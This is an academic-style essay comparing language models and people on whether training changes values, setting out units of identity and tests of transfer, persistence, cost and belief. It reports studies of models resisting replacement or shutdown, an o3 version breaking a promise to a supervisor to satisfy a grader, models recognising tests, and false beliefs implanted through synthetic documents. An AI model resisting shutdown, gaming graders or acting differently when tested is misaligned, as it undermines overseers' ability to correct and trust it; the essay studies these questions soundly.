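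Write access can also protect a value. A developer who finds that a training run has made a model malicious can reload the previous day's weights, but there is no earlier copy to restore when dementia makes a man indifferent to his relatives.

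## Which unit of a model to compare with which unit of a person

"The model" can mean the weights file, the assistant that people talk to, or something else. The same training run can change the model's values under one of these meanings but not under another. Whether reloading the previous day's weights restores anyone's values, or only a file, also depends on which meaning is used.

### What each unit keeps and remembers

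A model offers at least five units to choose from, and a person at least four.

| Unit | What persists | What it remembers | What would count as its values changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file, though training alters the numbers in it | What it learned in training, and nothing from conversations | Different priorities across many unrelated prompts |
| Default persona | The assistant's usual character, across conversations | Nothing from other conversations unless the company supplies a record | Different priorities in many conversations where nobody asked for them |
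| Prompted persona | The instructions that describe it | Whatever the prompt tells it about its past | Different priorities under the same instructions |
| One conversation | The text so far | Everything in the context | Different priorities by the end, including on matters nobody discussed |
| Product line | The name, the developer and some of the aims | Records and training data that developers reuse | Different priorities from one version to the next |
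| A whole life | One body and one continuous history | A good deal of what happened | Different priorities for years, at work and at home |
| A role | The duties, whoever has the job | What the job's holder remembers, plus the files | Different priorities in the job, whatever its holder does at home |
| A moment | A mood and a setting, briefly | Whatever comes to mind | Nothing, because a moment is too short for a lasting priority |
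| A population | Customs and institutions, while members come and go | Writings, stories and living memory | Members change their minds, or different people join |

A strict definition of what persists can settle the question in advance. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) defines five things that "I" could refer to when a model uses the word. On one definition, it refers to the exact weights, so any change to them produces a different individual. Fine-tuning could then never change a model's values, because it would always replace one model with another. This definition is consistent, but it is a poor basis for a comparison with people, since we don't think a person stops existing when their synapses change. If we count someone as the same person after learning, we should also count a model as the same model after training.

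Asking the model which unit it is doesn't help either, because training can change its answer. Hao and Ho trained five open models on short answers about what "I" refers to, using 1,200 examples for each definition and removing anything that expressed a preference. Before training, less than 1 per cent of the models' answers described an identical copy running elsewhere as "me". The figure was 70 per cent after training that defined "I" as the weights, and zero after training that defined it as one running process.

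The training also affected what the models chose in imagined scenarios. Those that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace the weights and delete every copy. But they approved of a shutdown 74 per cent of the time if an identical copy would take over, compared with 18 per cent if an unrelated model would. They may not have acquired a new value, because a model that already favoured its own continuation would make the same choices after learning a new account of what it was.

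### Superposition, role play, population or character

Kovač and colleagues rejected the individual as the right unit after finding that unrelated changes of context shifted ChatGPT's questionnaire scores. They attribute these shifts to the training text, which people wrote from many points of view, and to differences among the people who rate answers during fine-tuning. In their account of a model as a "superposition of perspectives", every prompt brings out some perspective, so researchers cannot question a model without one. The perspective need not be a character's, since a prompt may bring out the style of an automatic log file or of code that thousands of people wrote. Kovač and colleagues therefore want researchers to describe how a model's expressed values vary with context, including how far researchers can deliberately shift them with a prompt. On this view, a change in the values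 attributed to the weights would be a change in this whole pattern of variation.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chat assistant to an improvising actor who works out the part while playing it. Their example is the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a model may pick nothing and just give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the character a model plays is similar. At any point in a conversation, many characters fit the text so far, and each new line rules some out. In their view, only a character can appear to have values, and the network itself has no preferences and no "true authentic voice" behind the characters.

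The regeneration test also applies to values. If a model advises a customer to keep her savings in the bank, but to buy shares when she regenerates the reply, it had not settled on either. If it recommends the bank 99 times out of 100, it is reasonable to call that a commitment, even if the network stored no decision beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, which would probably answer less consistently than assistants. They also note that a model could commit to an object by writing it in a hidden monologue, and many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer.

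In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers must evaluate a model as a diverse population, because it has absorbed statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey in 625 invented situations, which varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk and hierarchy. They compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread within national groups among about 95,000 human respondents. Treated as populations, 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the least varied national group.

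But the result fits an individual at least as well. The spread within a country comes from differences between people, whereas a model's answers all come from the same weights in different situations. A closer human match would be one person answering for all 625 situations, who would presumably vary less than a nation. The scoring also makes the models look more uniform, because Zhang and colleagues averaged each model's possible answers to a question but took a single, possibly careless, answer from each human respondent.

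In Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a network learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute values to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as readers discuss the values of a character in a novel without attributing them to the paper it is printed on. On this account, retraining changes the model's values by changing what the Assistant is like.

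One of their experiments complicates this division. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant that the model would solve a problem about dice, and tails that it would help poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected the user's text. Either the Assistant persists when the model writes as someone else, or training gave the network a preference that doesn't belong to any one character.

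### Whether the default persona is an individual

The best reason to treat the default persona as an individual is that this helps us predict what it will do. If we know an assistant dislikes helping with harmful requests, we can guess that it will also object to retraining that would make it help. Marks and colleagues make this prediction about Claude, and we would not make it from a list of separate habits. The persona also recurs across millions of conversations, even though it doesn't remember them.

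The main difficulty is that a persona takes part in many conversations at once, and no person does anything similar. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes two ways to count candidates for a mind. On the instance-persona view, each stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps to one persona is a separate candidate. On the model-persona view, all the stretches with that persona form a single candidate, provided the same model produced them. If the first view is right, there are many short-lived individuals with the same character, and retraining would change none of their values because it would affect only conversations that had not begun.

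An assistant's character may also be too incoherent to count as one individual. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* claims that the major companies other than Anthropic put essentially no effort into making the Assistant consistent and coherent. If so, we might expect Anthropic's models to vary least, but in Zhang and colleagues' data they varied most among the leading closed models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a spread of 0.480, six times the 0.080 of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. However, a coherent character might still respond strongly to circumstances, as a tactful person does, and some of the prompts gave the model a situation to answer from. The size of the spread therefore doesn't establish whether a person or model has a character.

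Another objection is that some priorities may not belong to any persona. Marks and colleagues imagine a network trained to keep users engaged, which learns to switch between personas until one holds the user's attention. None of the personas need care about engagement, yet the system as a whole pursues it. Someone who studied only the default persona would miss this priority. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

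Treating the default persona as an individual is therefore a reasonable working assumption if the assistant keeps its priorities across conversations, which researchers have to check for each model. The assumption is safer for questions about character than for questions that depend on a life history, such as whether the persona has learned from its mistakes.

### Rules for a fair match

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) sets out rules for a similar problem in machine vision. It distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Two systems with the same competence can perform differently because they face different constraints. For example, some image-recognition networks confidently labelled a pattern of meaningless stripes a "crossword puzzle". This seemed unlike human judgement until the psychologist Chaz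 Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the networks' labels, which included "bagel" and "school bus" but not "none of these". People then agreed with the networks more often than chance.

A difference is more likely to be deep if it remains when each subject is tested in a way that suits it. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees' vocal tracts were unsuited to speech taught one chimpanzee sign language. He learned some words but not the grammar, so the difference between chimpanzees and humans probably wasn't only in the vocal tract.

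Firestone recommends limiting machines like humans, limiting humans like machines, and fitting the task to each. Applied to values, with one addition, his advice gives four rules:

- Give the model people's limits. In a test of persuasion, the context should include the earlier attempts, so that the persuader doesn't get a hundred fresh starts.
- Give people the model's limits. If the model has to answer "A" or "B" without explaining itself, or to play 60 characters in turn, people should have to do the same.
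- Choose tasks that mean the same thing to both, even if the details differ. Psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money, because a child may not care about a cheque.
- Use the behaviour of actual people as the standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman systems against an inflated picture of what humans can do. A model that gives in to an argument should be compared with people who heard the same argument, and not with a saint.

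The unit of a model and the unit of a person should keep and remember about the same amount. A new conversation with a model is closer to a customer's first conversation with a second employee who has the same training as the first. It is a poor match for a conversation with the first employee a day later, because that employee remembers the customer from the day before.

These rules have limits. Competence concerns knowledge, and people are more willing to believe in hidden knowledge than in hidden values. Anyone could defend a model that lies by saying that it is honest underneath and that the prompt interfered. This defense is the layer account of valuing, and it needs evidence of the underlying state. Equal constraints can also exclude what we want to study. If the worry is that a thief could retrain a stolen model, a comparison that denies the thief access to the weights would be fair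 but wouldn't help us assess that risk.

### One training run under three pairings

Suppose a company runs an advice assistant called Fern. Testers ask it 1,000 questions about savings, careers, holidays and health, and it recommends the cautious option 80 per cent of the time. The company then fine-tunes a copy of the weights on a few thousand conversations about careers in which the assistant favours bold choices. The new version recommends caution only 35 per cent of the time, with the change appearing on all four subjects, though nobody has told it to be bold. The company releases this version under the same name and stores the old one.

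If we compare the weights to a person, Fern's values have changed. The same entity used to put safety first and now usually doesn't, across many situations and without any instruction or incentive at the time. We would also say Anna's values had changed if she returned from a year abroad and began recommending bold choices to everyone about everything.

If we match the weights with a population, the change may be in who is likely to speak. As with the honest assistant and the crook, suppose the weights can produce two characters: a cautious one, who recommends caution 95 per cent of the time, and a bold one, who does so 20 per cent of the time. If the cautious character gives a share s of the answers, the overall rate of cautious advice is

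0.95s + 0.20(1 − s)

This equals 0.80 when s is 0.8 and 0.35 when s is 0.2. Training could therefore have reduced the cautious character's share from 80 to 20 per cent without changing either character. Similarly, a town council can become bolder after an election even though no councillor has changed her mind.

The population pairing doesn't guarantee this verdict. The characters' shares might have stayed at 80 and 20 per cent while the cautious one came to recommend caution only about 39 per cent of the time. Testers could distinguish the two explanations by prompting the model for the cautious character before and after training. If that character still recommends caution 95 per cent of the time after training, the change is in which character speaks. Marks and colleagues discuss the more general idea that fine-tuning makes some hypotheses about the speaker more probable and others less,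 but they find a strict version of it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

If we compare the new version to a successor in a job, nobody's values changed. The old Fern is in storage and would still recommend caution 80 per cent of the time. Similarly, when a cautious bank manager retires and a bold one takes over, customers get different advice, but neither manager's values have changed.

This third verdict depends on the company having trained a copy. If it had trained the original file instead, the released version would be identical, number for number, but there would be no old Fern in storage. It would be strange if the existence of a backup decided whether training had changed anyone's values. The successor pairing describes the product's history well but reveals little about what the training did to the network.

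### Choosing a pairing for each question

The three verdicts on Fern are compatible, because each answers a different question. The right pairing depends on what somebody needs to know.

| Question | Unit of the model | Unit of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders give it a different lasting priority? | Weights, before and after training | A person, before and after years of influence |
| Can somebody argue it out of a priority? | One conversation | A person during one conversation |
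| What could users get it to do? | Weights, across many prompts | A population |
| How will it treat the next customer? | Default persona, with the company's system prompt | An employee in a role |
| Will the service be the same next year? | Product line | Successive holders of a job |

The first row, the original claim about hours and years, compares suitable units but very unequal kinds of influence. The second row compares more equal kinds of influence but does not cover retraining.

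Judging whether customers can rely on a deployed system requires more than one comparison. Fern's usual conduct is best compared with that of a single employee, but this comparison makes rare failures easy to overlook. If Fern gives reckless advice in one conversation in a thousand, a service with a million conversations a month will give a thousand customers reckless advice. Copies of Fern also share the same weights, so a prompt that misleads one will probably mislead the others, whereas a bank with 500 human advisers has some protection because they differ, and a trick that fools one may not fool another.

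*This Is So Claude!* discusses a suitable account of AI systems as artefacts, on which a system remains the same system as long as it is equally trustworthy in the same contexts, whatever its physical make-up. An adviser could therefore remain the same adviser across different files, or be replaced by a different one in a release with the same name. By this standard the bold Fern is a new adviser, and the old version's record is not a reason to trust it. Zhang and colleagues found that values shift between releases of the same family of models, and conclude that any report of a model's values must state the version. A customer who has taken Fern's advice for years needs to know the version more than she needs to know whether Fern's values changed.

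## Measurements that would show a changed value

A customer may only need Fern's version number, but the company that retrained Fern may want to know whether Fern's priorities have changed. To be useful for comparing people with models, a test for that change would also have to work on a human adviser.

Suppose an adviser, either a person or a model, helps people choose between a cautious option and a bold one. Researchers first decide which unit they are testing, such as one employee over a year or one set of weights before and after training. They then record the adviser's choices in four situations: savings, careers, holidays and health. The intervention, which may be a bonus, a course or a training run, concerns only savings. The researchers measure all four situations before the intervention, during it and after it ends, and run four checks:

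- Transfer: the change also appears in advice about careers, holidays and health.
- Persistence: the change remains after the intervention ends.
- Cost: the adviser gives something up to act on the new priority.
- Fixed beliefs and incentives: the change remains when the adviser believes the same facts and faces the same rewards as before.

The researchers record choices because self-descriptions can differ from behaviour, as *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports of language models. They also compare choices across conditions rather than relying on how often a behaviour occurs. *Propensity Inference* (2026) illustrates the reason with models that resist being shut down. Researchers often design scenarios to elicit this resistance, so its frequency reveals little about its cause. Varying whether the model is under threat better distinguishes between the possible explanations.

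Even the "before" score needs to be measured in several situations, because a question with no task attached is itself one situation rather than a neutral baseline. Trhlik and colleagues found that all five models they tested ranked rich Western countries and their allies higher when given no writing task than they did on average across tasks.

The test also needs a comparison group. For people, this can be similar people who skip the intervention. For a model, it can be an identical copy, but an untouched copy may not be enough. When Wu and colleagues trained three models on emotionally neutral replies, the models chose the reply expressing a sense of worth 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. A researcher who compared a "worthy" model only with an untouched copy would have attributed to the belief an effect that neutral training also produces.

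### Latent state–trait theory

If the adviser's score rises between Monday and Friday, the adviser may have changed, the week may have been unusual, or the rise may be chance. Latent state–trait theory is a way of separating these possibilities. Steyer, Mayer and colleagues (2015), in *A Theory of States and Traits*, revised it so that it covers consistency, variability and change in behaviour. As Heo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models*, write it, a score at time t has three parts:

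Yₜ = ξₜ + ζₜ + εₜ

The lasting part, ξₜ, is the person's expected score at this time, averaged over the situations they might be in. The situational part, ζₜ, is how far the present situation moves the expected score from that average. The rest is error, εₜ. For example, an adviser whose lasting level of caution is 60 might score 10 points higher on the day of a stock market crash and lose 4 points by misreading a question, giving 60 + 10 − 4 = 66.

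In the revised theory, the lasting part, ξ, belongs to a person at a particular time, so it can change as experience changes the person. A changed value should appear as a difference between ξ before and after the intervention. But a difference in ξ doesn't necessarily mean that a value changed, because a new habit, skill or belief can also change ξ.

The theory also divides up the variance of scores across people. Suppose the lasting part has a variance of 50, the situational part 30 and error 20. The share due to the lasting part, called consistency, is 0.5, the share due to situations, called occasion specificity, is 0.3, and reliability is their sum, 0.8. If nobody's lasting level changes and the situations on two days are unrelated, the scores on those days will correlate at only 0.5, even though the questions measure people's states quite precisely. So a low correlation over time doesn't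 necessarily mean that a questionnaire is poor or that anyone's values have changed.

To estimate these variances, researchers have to ask at least two similar questions on each occasion. Answers to both questions on the same occasion share the lasting and situational parts, so their covariance is 50 + 30 = 80. Answers to different questions on different occasions share only the lasting part, so their covariance is 50. The difference, 30, is the situational variance. With only one question per occasion, researchers cannot separate situational variance from error variance. In simulations by Heo and colleagues, a model with one measure per occasion underestimated reliability by about half when situations had a large influence. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) has a similar problem. It attributes 72 to 74 per cent of the variance in Reddit users' psychological profiles to differences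 within each person, but Harry and Feng (2026) point out in *Personas Are Not People* that this figure includes measurement noise.

People and models need different kinds of repetition.

| Part of the score | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting part | The same people on several days, before and after the intervention | Many new conversations across all the situations, before and after the intervention |
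| Situational part | Several similar questions on each occasion | Several similar questions in each context |
| Error | Differences between answers to similar questions on one occasion | Repeated runs of one prompt, and differences between paraphrases |

Averages can also hide a change. If an adviser becomes more cautious about health and equally bolder about careers, ξ stays the same. Researchers can detect this by putting people in the same few situations on every occasion and estimating a separate lasting level for each. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, illustrate this with 425 people who described their personalities both online and offline, on two occasions about 11 days apart. They say that the full version, which also accounts for differences between measurement methods, generally needs 300 to 500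 people.

Simulating those people with a language model to save money could make human priorities look steadier than they are. Harry and Feng found that simulated people with fixed written profiles behaved almost the same in every situation, whereas real people vary much more.

How often to repeat a question depends on how much the model's answers vary. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), GPT-4o's scores on one trait had a variance of 1.4 across repeated tests, while a small Llama model's scores on another trait had a variance of 14.6. But more answers don't make up for too few training runs. Ten thousand answers from one retrained model measure that model precisely, but it is still only one treated subject, and training on the same examples in a different order might have produced a different result. Wu and colleagues therefore trained four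 of their models three times each and got similar results.

### Three changes on a scale from 0 to 100

Three hypothetical advisers are each scored by the percentage of choices in which they recommend caution. The intervention concerns only savings, so savings is called the "trained situation", even if the intervention is a bonus. In that situation, each adviser's score rises from 40 to 80.

| Adviser | Trained situation: before, during, after | Other situations: before, during, after | Persistence | Transfer |
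|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | 40, 80, 42 | 40, 41, 40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Narrow habit | 40, 80, 78 | 40, 42, 41 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Candidate value change | 40, 80, 74 | 40, 65, 62 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The last two columns come from these formulas:

persistence = (trained after − trained before) / (trained during − trained before)

transfer = (others during − others before) / (trained during − trained before)

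For the candidate value change, persistence is (74 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 34/40 = 0.85, and transfer is (65 − 40) / 40 = 0.63. Testing only savings advice during the intervention would show no difference between the three advisers. Testing it again afterwards would identify the adviser who wanted the bonus, but would rank the narrow habit above the candidate value change. Tests in the other situations distinguish those two.

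We should also ask whether the change in the other situations lasts. The candidate keeps 22 of its 25 extra points there, or 0.88. The narrow habit keeps 1 of its 2, or 0.5, but that ratio means very little because the original gain was so small.

Even the candidate's transfer may be less certain than it looks. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.63 would run from about 0.24 to 1.0 if each score came from 100 independent choices, and from 0.50 to 0.75 if each came from 1,000.

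### How transfer and persistence can mislead

High transfer is evidence against a narrow habit only if the new situations don't share incidental features with the training examples. Suppose the training on savings questions always paired cautious advice with formal language. The model may have learned to prefer whichever option sounds formal, and it would then also choose the cautious option in questions about careers and health if that option sounds formal there too.

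*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to detect this. The researchers showed nine models a user's past choices, in which a value always went with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose the option that avoided harm, which was also the formal one. They then offered an informal option that avoided harm and a formal option that served a different value, and asked which the user would choose. The models followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were predicting somebody else's choices from examples in a prompt, so the result does not measure their own values. But researchers could use the same design after training an adviser, by testing it on bold options in formal language and cautious options in casual language.

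Transfer can also be too broad to show a changed value. A damaged model, or a tired person who always picks the first option, may answer differently in every situation. To detect such cases, researchers can swap the order of the options and include questions that a new concern for safety shouldn't affect, such as arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues' results would easily pass an ordinary transfer check. In their ten models, the shift on kinds of question outside the training was 0.70 to 1.38 times the shift on the kind used in training. But the adjusted results for one Llama model suggested that certain sentences may simply have become more likely in every context.

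Low transfer can mislead too. An adviser who has come to care about safety may give the same holiday advice as before because she doesn't think holidays are dangerous. Researchers need to ask how risky she thinks each option is before they conclude that her concern is narrow.

If a change in behavior persists after a payment or instruction ends, that counts against explaining it by the payment or instruction alone. But persistence may not show a changed value. The increase in late pick-ups in Haifa outlasted the fine, quite possibly because parents had learned that nothing worse would happen. People can also genuinely change their minds about what matters and then change them back, and a test six months later would miss it.

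### What the adviser will give up

An adviser gives up nothing by recommending caution if both options bring the same reward. To find out how much caution matters to the adviser, researchers could promise a donation to a good cause for every bold recommendation and raise the amount until the adviser switches to the bold option. If the adviser switched at £2 before the intervention and switches at £15 afterwards, the adviser is now willing to give up more for caution. This counts against the explanation that the adviser is only being polite to the researchers or repeating an approved phrase.

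The loss has to matter to whoever bears it. A rich employee may not notice losing £15, and a model may not care about losses that would alarm people. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) varied who would bear the consequences of a model's risky choices. The GLM model's willingness to take risks changed only when the consequences fell on another AI. Anthropic's Sonnet also responded when money for a person was at stake, but not when it would bear the consequences itself. Sonnet's willingness to sacrifice its own resources might therefore not show how highly it valued the alternative. Researchers should first check that the loss changes the adviser's choices about unrelated matters, and that the intervention has not changed how much the adviser cares about the loss.

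A person may also give up a lot for something they don't value. The patients who gambled compulsively while taking Parkinson's drugs could lose a great deal of money and hate what they were doing. Measuring how much a person will give up shows how strong a motive is, so researchers still need to ask whether the person endorses that motive when calm.

Removing the benefit of an action, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, tests whether the action has become a habit. An action aimed at a reward should stop when the reward loses its worth, while a habit may continue. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillan and colleagues on people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned to make the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but more often kept responding after the experimenters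 told them that some of the rewards were now worthless. The equivalent test for the adviser is a customer whose insurer will refund any loss in full. If the adviser still recommends cautious savings just as insistently, the recommendation may have become a habit.

### When only a belief has changed

Suppose a fourth adviser reads a report claiming that people regret bold choices far more often than cautious ones, whatever the subject. She starts recommending caution more often, and continues after the researchers stop showing her the report. They then tell her, truthfully, that the report's writer invented the data.

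| Situation | Before | During | After | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40 | 80 | 76 | 42 |
| Others | 40 | 66 | 63 | 41 |

Persistence is 36/40 = 0.90 and transfer is 26/40 = 0.65, both slightly higher than for the candidate value change. She would probably also pass the cost check, since she thinks caution will save her customers from regret. But she always wanted to spare them regret. The report only changed her belief about how to do it, and almost all of the change disappears once she learns the truth.

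The correction is informative only if it removes the false belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes how training on invented documents can implant false facts in a model. Models trained this way usually kept the false belief when another model argued against it, while models that had only read the falsehood in a prompt often gave it up. A retrained adviser that stays cautious after reading a correction may therefore still believe the report, so researchers need to measure the belief separately. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses three measures: whether the belief affects estimates several steps removed from the original claim, whether it survives a challenge, and whether the model represents it internally like ordinary knowledge. The first two measures also work for people.

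Some of what people value depends on their beliefs. Someone may start caring about lobsters because she thinks they feel pain, and stop if she decides they don't. The check would classify this as a change of belief. That is right if she cared about preventing pain throughout, but it is odd to say that she never valued the lobsters. The check works better for basic priorities than for the particular things people value because of them.

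An adviser may also have beliefs about what other people will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) varied such beliefs by training two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and other documents that made opposite claims. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Neither set of documents described how a model had behaved, so the copies couldn't imitate an example.

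The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Someone who tested only the late copy that had learned that honesty was rewarded would have seen it keep its promise 91 per cent of the time, and might have concluded that it valued honesty. A model with a lasting priority for honesty should rarely break the promise under either belief.

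The opposing claims prevent a problem that Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. Their earlier trials described the wishes of only one authority. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code, it inferred that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. Stating that two authorities want opposite things blocks this inference. The documents can still have other effects. The earlier version of o3 broke fewer promises under both beliefs than it had before reading any documents, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty had made honesty more salient to the model.

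Researchers can't implant opposite beliefs in two copies of an employee, but they can tell her the truth about the stakes, keep her pay the same whatever she recommends, and ask her to bet on what she expects to happen. These steps hold her beliefs and incentives roughly constant, though she may still suspect that her manager prefers caution.

### What internal evidence could add

Even with the four checks, we can't determine what an agent values from its behaviour without some assumptions about how it chooses. Evidence about the mechanism can narrow the possibilities further, as an old dispute about animals shows.

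Dogs and rats that receive shocks they can't escape often fail to escape later shocks, even when they could. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier thought the animals had learned that nothing they did would help. On a rival account, passivity is the natural response to long shocks, and animals that can stop the shocks learn to suppress it. Schulz and Scheuber explain that both accounts fitted decades of behavioural results. Amat and colleagues then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats turned a wheel to stop shocks. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but a day later, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control over the shocks. Only the rival account predicted this result.

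To test the candidate value change, researchers would look for a mechanism that training altered and that operates in all four situations. If they undo the alteration and the share of cautious advice falls back to about 40 per cent for savings, careers, holidays and health alike, while the adviser's knowledge and skills stay the same, one shared cause is a good explanation. If undoing it affects only savings, and careers and health turn out to depend on separate mechanisms, the adviser may have acquired several separate habits.

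Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained on beliefs about themselves. They took the direction in which training had moved a model's internal activity on 12 questions of the trained kind, and added it to an untrained copy. On other kinds of question, this reproduced at most 30 to 60 per cent of the shift from training, depending on the model. They also removed the part of the training specific to one belief. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the trained belief's share of choices with the same positive or negative tone from 51.1 to 44.8 per cent, where chance would give 33.3. Removing the part for a different belief lowered it only to 49.9. A shared mechanism therefore accounts for some of the change, but the small drop suggests that much of the change has another source or that the method removed only part of the mechanism.

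A shared mechanism can still be a belief, a mood or a persona. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) also warns that an intervention may change several relevant things at once, making it hard to tell which mattered. Researchers should therefore repeat the belief check after altering the mechanism. The mechanism looks more like a priority if the adviser becomes bolder but still expects bold choices to go badly, and more like a belief if its expectations change too.

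Internal evidence is much easier to get from models than from people. A fair comparison would first report the four behavioural checks for both, then the internal evidence separately. Otherwise a model might seem to have a better-established value just because researchers could look inside it.

### Thresholds, recognised tests and copies

Any cut-off for transfer, such as 0.5, would be arbitrary. The score also depends on which situations researchers choose. If they added an equal number of unrelated situations in which the candidate's advice didn't change, its transfer would drop from 0.63 to 0.31. Researchers should choose the situations and any threshold before they see the results, use the same ones for people and models, and publish the scores. The lack of a natural cut-off is a reason to treat value change as a matter of degree, but it doesn't make the incentive hard to distinguish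 from the candidate value change.

A more serious worry is that an adviser may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed a conflict between the grader and the user, decided that it was a trap, and sided with the user because they thought the test would reward that. People also pick up on what experimenters expect. If this raised every score equally, it would cancel out when researchers subtracted the "before" score from the "after" score. It distorts the comparison most when the intervention makes the adviser better at spotting tests or teaches it what the testers want.

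Schulz and Scheuber propose two ways to check whether a model is only giving the expected answers. One, for changes produced by a prompt, is to show the same material to models from other developers and ask them to predict the result. If they predict it correctly, the tested model may just be continuing the text as human writing would lead one to expect. They tried this on an experiment in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events. Three models from other developers correctly predicted the direction and size of the effect.

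For a change produced by training, researchers can put the training examples into the prompt of a copy of the model that hasn't had that training. If the copy changes in the same way, the result doesn't show that training did more than a description could. Both methods are good at exposing weak evidence, but a match does not prove that the model lacks the value, because someone who really cares about caution is also predictable. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies of psychiatric or similar states in machines, and none had used either method.

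People can't be copied or restored, so researchers have to assign them to groups at random. This can show that a course made employees more cautious on average, but not which employees it changed. An employee who has already faced the cost check may also answer differently when the researchers correct her beliefs, and she will remember the questions from before the course. Extra groups that skip some of the checks can show how large these effects are. With a model, researchers can save the weights after training and start every check from that saved state, so they can be more certain about what caused a change. This doesn't make the change larger or more lasting than the employee's.

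### Three meanings of "after"

A prompt, a training run and a bonus end in different ways, so persistence may not be the easiest measure to compare, even though it is a simple fraction.

| Intervention | What ends | What remains | A comparable time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instruction | The earlier text, if the same conversation continues | Later in that conversation, after a message withdrawing the instruction |
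| Training run | The changes to the weights | The new weights | After a set amount of further training on unrelated material |
| Human incentive | The payments | Memories, habits and expectations | After weeks or months of ordinary life |

Schulz and Scheuber separate changes in the context from changes in the weights by starting a new conversation with nothing carried over. This is a good way to find where a change is stored, but a poor measure of how firmly the model holds a value, because the system's design largely fixes the result in advance, at close to 0 for a prompt and close to 1 for training.

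People never start fresh the way a language model does in a new conversation, because what happens on one occasion carries over to the next. In a study of people's relationships, *Analyzing Stability and Change in Dyadic Attachment* accounts for this by adding a link between neighbouring occasions to the latent state–trait model. Without this link, researchers could mistake the fading effects of a recent event for part of a lasting trait.

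Further training is the closest thing a model has to going about daily life, but nobody knows how many training examples correspond to a month at work. Researchers can test repeatedly and publish all the results instead of picking a single moment. A reader could then see that the model lost half its extra caution after, say, 1,000 unrelated examples and that the employee lost half of hers after three months, without assuming the two periods are equivalent.
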